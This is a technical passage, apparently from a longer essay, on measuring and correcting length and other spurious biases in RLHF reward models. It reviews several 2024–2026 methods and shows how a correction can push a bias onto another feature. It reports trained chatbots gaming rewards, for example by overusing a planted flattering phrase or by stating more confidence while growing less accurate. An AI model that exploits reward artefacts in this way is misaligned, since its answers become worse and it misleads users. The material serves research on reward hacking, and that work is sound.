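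Suppose the developer regards a human slope of less than 0.5 points per 100 words as negligible. The experiment's standard error was 0.75, so the 90% interval is 1.0 ± 1.645 × 0.75, or about −0.2 to 2.2. Length fails the test because this interval extends beyond 0.5. If the true slope were zero, the developer would need a standard error of about 0.17 to have an 80% chance of passing. That would require 19 times as many ratings, or about 230,000 conversations instead of 12,000.

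A very large study can produce the opposite result, an effect that is significantly above zero but still passes the equivalence test. For example, an estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 is significant, and its 90% interval runs only from 0.04 to 0.36. People would then have a real preference for length, but one too small to be worth rewarding.

The margin should depend on how far training is likely to move the feature. If responses might grow by 200 words, a margin of 0.5 points per 100 words allows an error of up to 1 point in approval. The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the ratings, because afterwards they could pick one wide enough for length to pass, such as 2.5.

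### Subtracting the excess

The most direct correction subtracts the unwanted part of the slope from every score:

corrected score = r(x, y) − (b_R − b_H) × length

Here b_R and b_H are the reward slope and the human slope, both converted to the scale of the score. The correction gives the reward model the human slope, at least on responses like those in the study.

Estimating b_R from a correlation across all prompts can make the correction fail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published method that removes the overall relationship between length and reward. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. The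 correction had replaced one length bias with another that affects training, because training compares responses to the same prompt.

A correction can also fail on data it wasn't designed for. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that, on such data, a length correction increased one reward model's correlation with length from 0.369 to 0.441.

### Retraining on altered pairs

Other corrections retrain the reward model, often on pairs of responses that differ in a controlled way. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) had a language model lengthen or shorten responses without changing their meaning. They classified a reward model's preference between two responses as length bias if more than half of these changes reversed it. They found this bias in 47% of about 50,000 pairs. For each such pair, they shortened the favoured response to match the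 other's length and trained the reward model to prefer the other one. They also added pairs of equally long responses in which one had worse content.

A chatbot trained with the corrected reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for one trained with the original. This rate is an automatic judge's estimate of how often the chatbot would beat a reference model if response length had no effect. But the corrected reward model got only 50.6% of comparisons right on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models rank better responses above worse ones, compared with 48.6% for the original and 50% for guessing. The correction clearly reduced the reliance on length, but there is little sign that it made the reward model better at judging content.

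*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that asks a language model to list the qualities that should matter, such as factuality and relevance, and then to improve or worsen one quality at a time. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so any remaining preference must come from something else, such as length or style. With one 9-billion-parameter base model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8%.

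An earlier method, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), reuses responses from other prompts instead of rewriting any. It adds comparisons to the training data, labeled by two rules: a response written for the actual prompt beats one written for a different prompt, and two responses written for other prompts tie. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on its reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

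RRM treats any preference that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artefact. That is reasonable for a stock opening phrase, but people may value clear writing whatever the question, and RRM would wrongly treat that preference as an artefact too. It could also miss artefacts that do depend on the prompt, such as a reward model overvaluing lists only for recipes.

### Penalties and learned separation

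A developer can also leave the training pairs alone and penalize the reward model for depending on a feature. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into groups by the feature, for example into five ranges of length, and add a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × (sum of the differences between the groups' reward distributions)

A larger λ makes the distributions more alike. This can remove legitimate score differences, because long responses may deserve higher scores on average if they tend to explain more. A second version therefore compares the groups once among preferred responses and once among rejected ones.

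To test the method, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. After training with an ordinary reward model, the chatbot used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7% of test prompts. The second version of the penalty reduced that share to 19.8%. In another experiment, on film reviews that mentioned music, the same version reduced bias but lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 55.7%.

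*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) presents CausalRM, a reward model intended to exclude irrelevant features without anyone having to name them. CausalRM divides its internal representation of a response into two parts and calculates the score from only one. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while the representation is trained to make that network fail. Irrelevant features such as length should then collect in the part that the score doesn't use.

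They also planted a phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", mostly in preferred responses. On test data with the phrase added at random, CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate than a version trained on clean data, while a standard reward model lost 11.4 points. An earlier method that compresses the representation but doesn't divide it lost 4.0 points, so compression may account for much of the protection.

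CausalRM learns what matters only from people's choices. If length predicts those choices because it accompanies thoroughness, the second network could use it too, so training would favor moving length into the part that determines the score. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can recover the relevant factors without a list of spurious ones if different raters rely on sufficiently different features. But the proof assumes that no spurious factor influences every rater. If every rater liked flattery, for example, the model could not distinguish it from a relevant factor.

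| Method | What the developer has to specify | Why it treats a feature as spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Length | The researchers assume it |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Nothing spurious, but a language model lists the qualities that matter | The feature is not on the list |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing | Its appeal doesn't depend on the prompt |
| Wang and colleagues | The feature to penalize | The user believes it |
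| Yang and colleagues | Nothing | The model learns a division from people's choices |

None of these five studies used human judges to test whether the features it removed affect quality. A natural-variation study could test this for methods that target a named feature. It would also show how much to correct, since a developer could increase λ only until the reward slope matched the human slope. For methods that don't need a list of features, a developer can still check the finished reward model against the human slope.

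### Why the estimate may not survive training

A reward model that agrees with people about today's responses may disagree with them about the responses that training produces. One reason is that a feature's effect can change outside the range that people have rated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approval depends on length as follows:

approval = 62 − ((words − 300) / 100)²

Extra words raise approval up to a length of 300 words and lower it after that. Current responses are 100 to 200 words long, and approval rises from 58% to 61% over that range. The reward model also adds 3 points per 100 words, so it passes the test.

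| Words | Actual approval | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 58% |
| 200 | 61% | 61% |
| 300 | 62% | 64% |
| 400 | 61% | 67% |
| 500 | 58% | 70% |

If training lengthens responses from 200 words to 500, predicted approval rises by 9 points while actual approval falls by 3. Collecting more ratings of the current responses would not reveal this gap, because none of them are long enough.

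Training can also change which other properties occur with a feature. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward that included a penalty for length. As they increased the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Runs without the penalty showed neither change, so the penalty was responsible. This is probably because expressing doubt makes responses longer and reward models favour confident answers.

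Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The experiment used one small model and a penalty they had not matched to any human slope, so a more carefully chosen correction might do less damage. The result shows, however, that a correction can achieve its stated aim and still make the answers worse.

Tests on existing responses can miss such problems because training makes some rare responses common. In the usual mathematical description, the ideal result of training is

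new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. As an invented example, take β = 0.2 and a style of answer that scores 1 point above the alternatives. Training multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148. A style that appeared once in 1,000 responses would then appear in about 13% of them, although a test set might have contained hardly any examples of it.

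Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. The same reward model and correction, with identical results on a fixed test set, can improve one language model and harm another, depending on how each wrote before training. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every response. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models or related training methods, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

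### Estimating the effects again

The remedy is to repeat the study on responses from the newly trained model. A developer can start with a small trial, such as a short training run or best-of-N selection, which samples several responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting models and measuring at least length, confidence and flattery, regardless of which feature the correction targeted. A bias could still move to a feature nobody measured, so people also need to compare the new model's responses with the old one's.

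The developer then estimates both slopes again, using fresh ratings of the new responses. In the example of the curved effect, suppose the developer pauses training when responses average 300 words. Approval is the same at 250 and 350 words, so the human slope is zero, but the reward slope is still 3. The developer should correct the reward model at this point. If the developer waits until responses average 500 words, the human slope will be negative, since approval falls by 4 points between 450 and 550 words, and users will already have received worse answers.

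Training may also remove the variation the new estimate needs. If the new model nearly always writes lists, few of its response pairs will be discordant. The developer can preserve some variation by using the system prompt to request plain paragraphs in a random share of conversations, provided the instruction changes little besides the layout.
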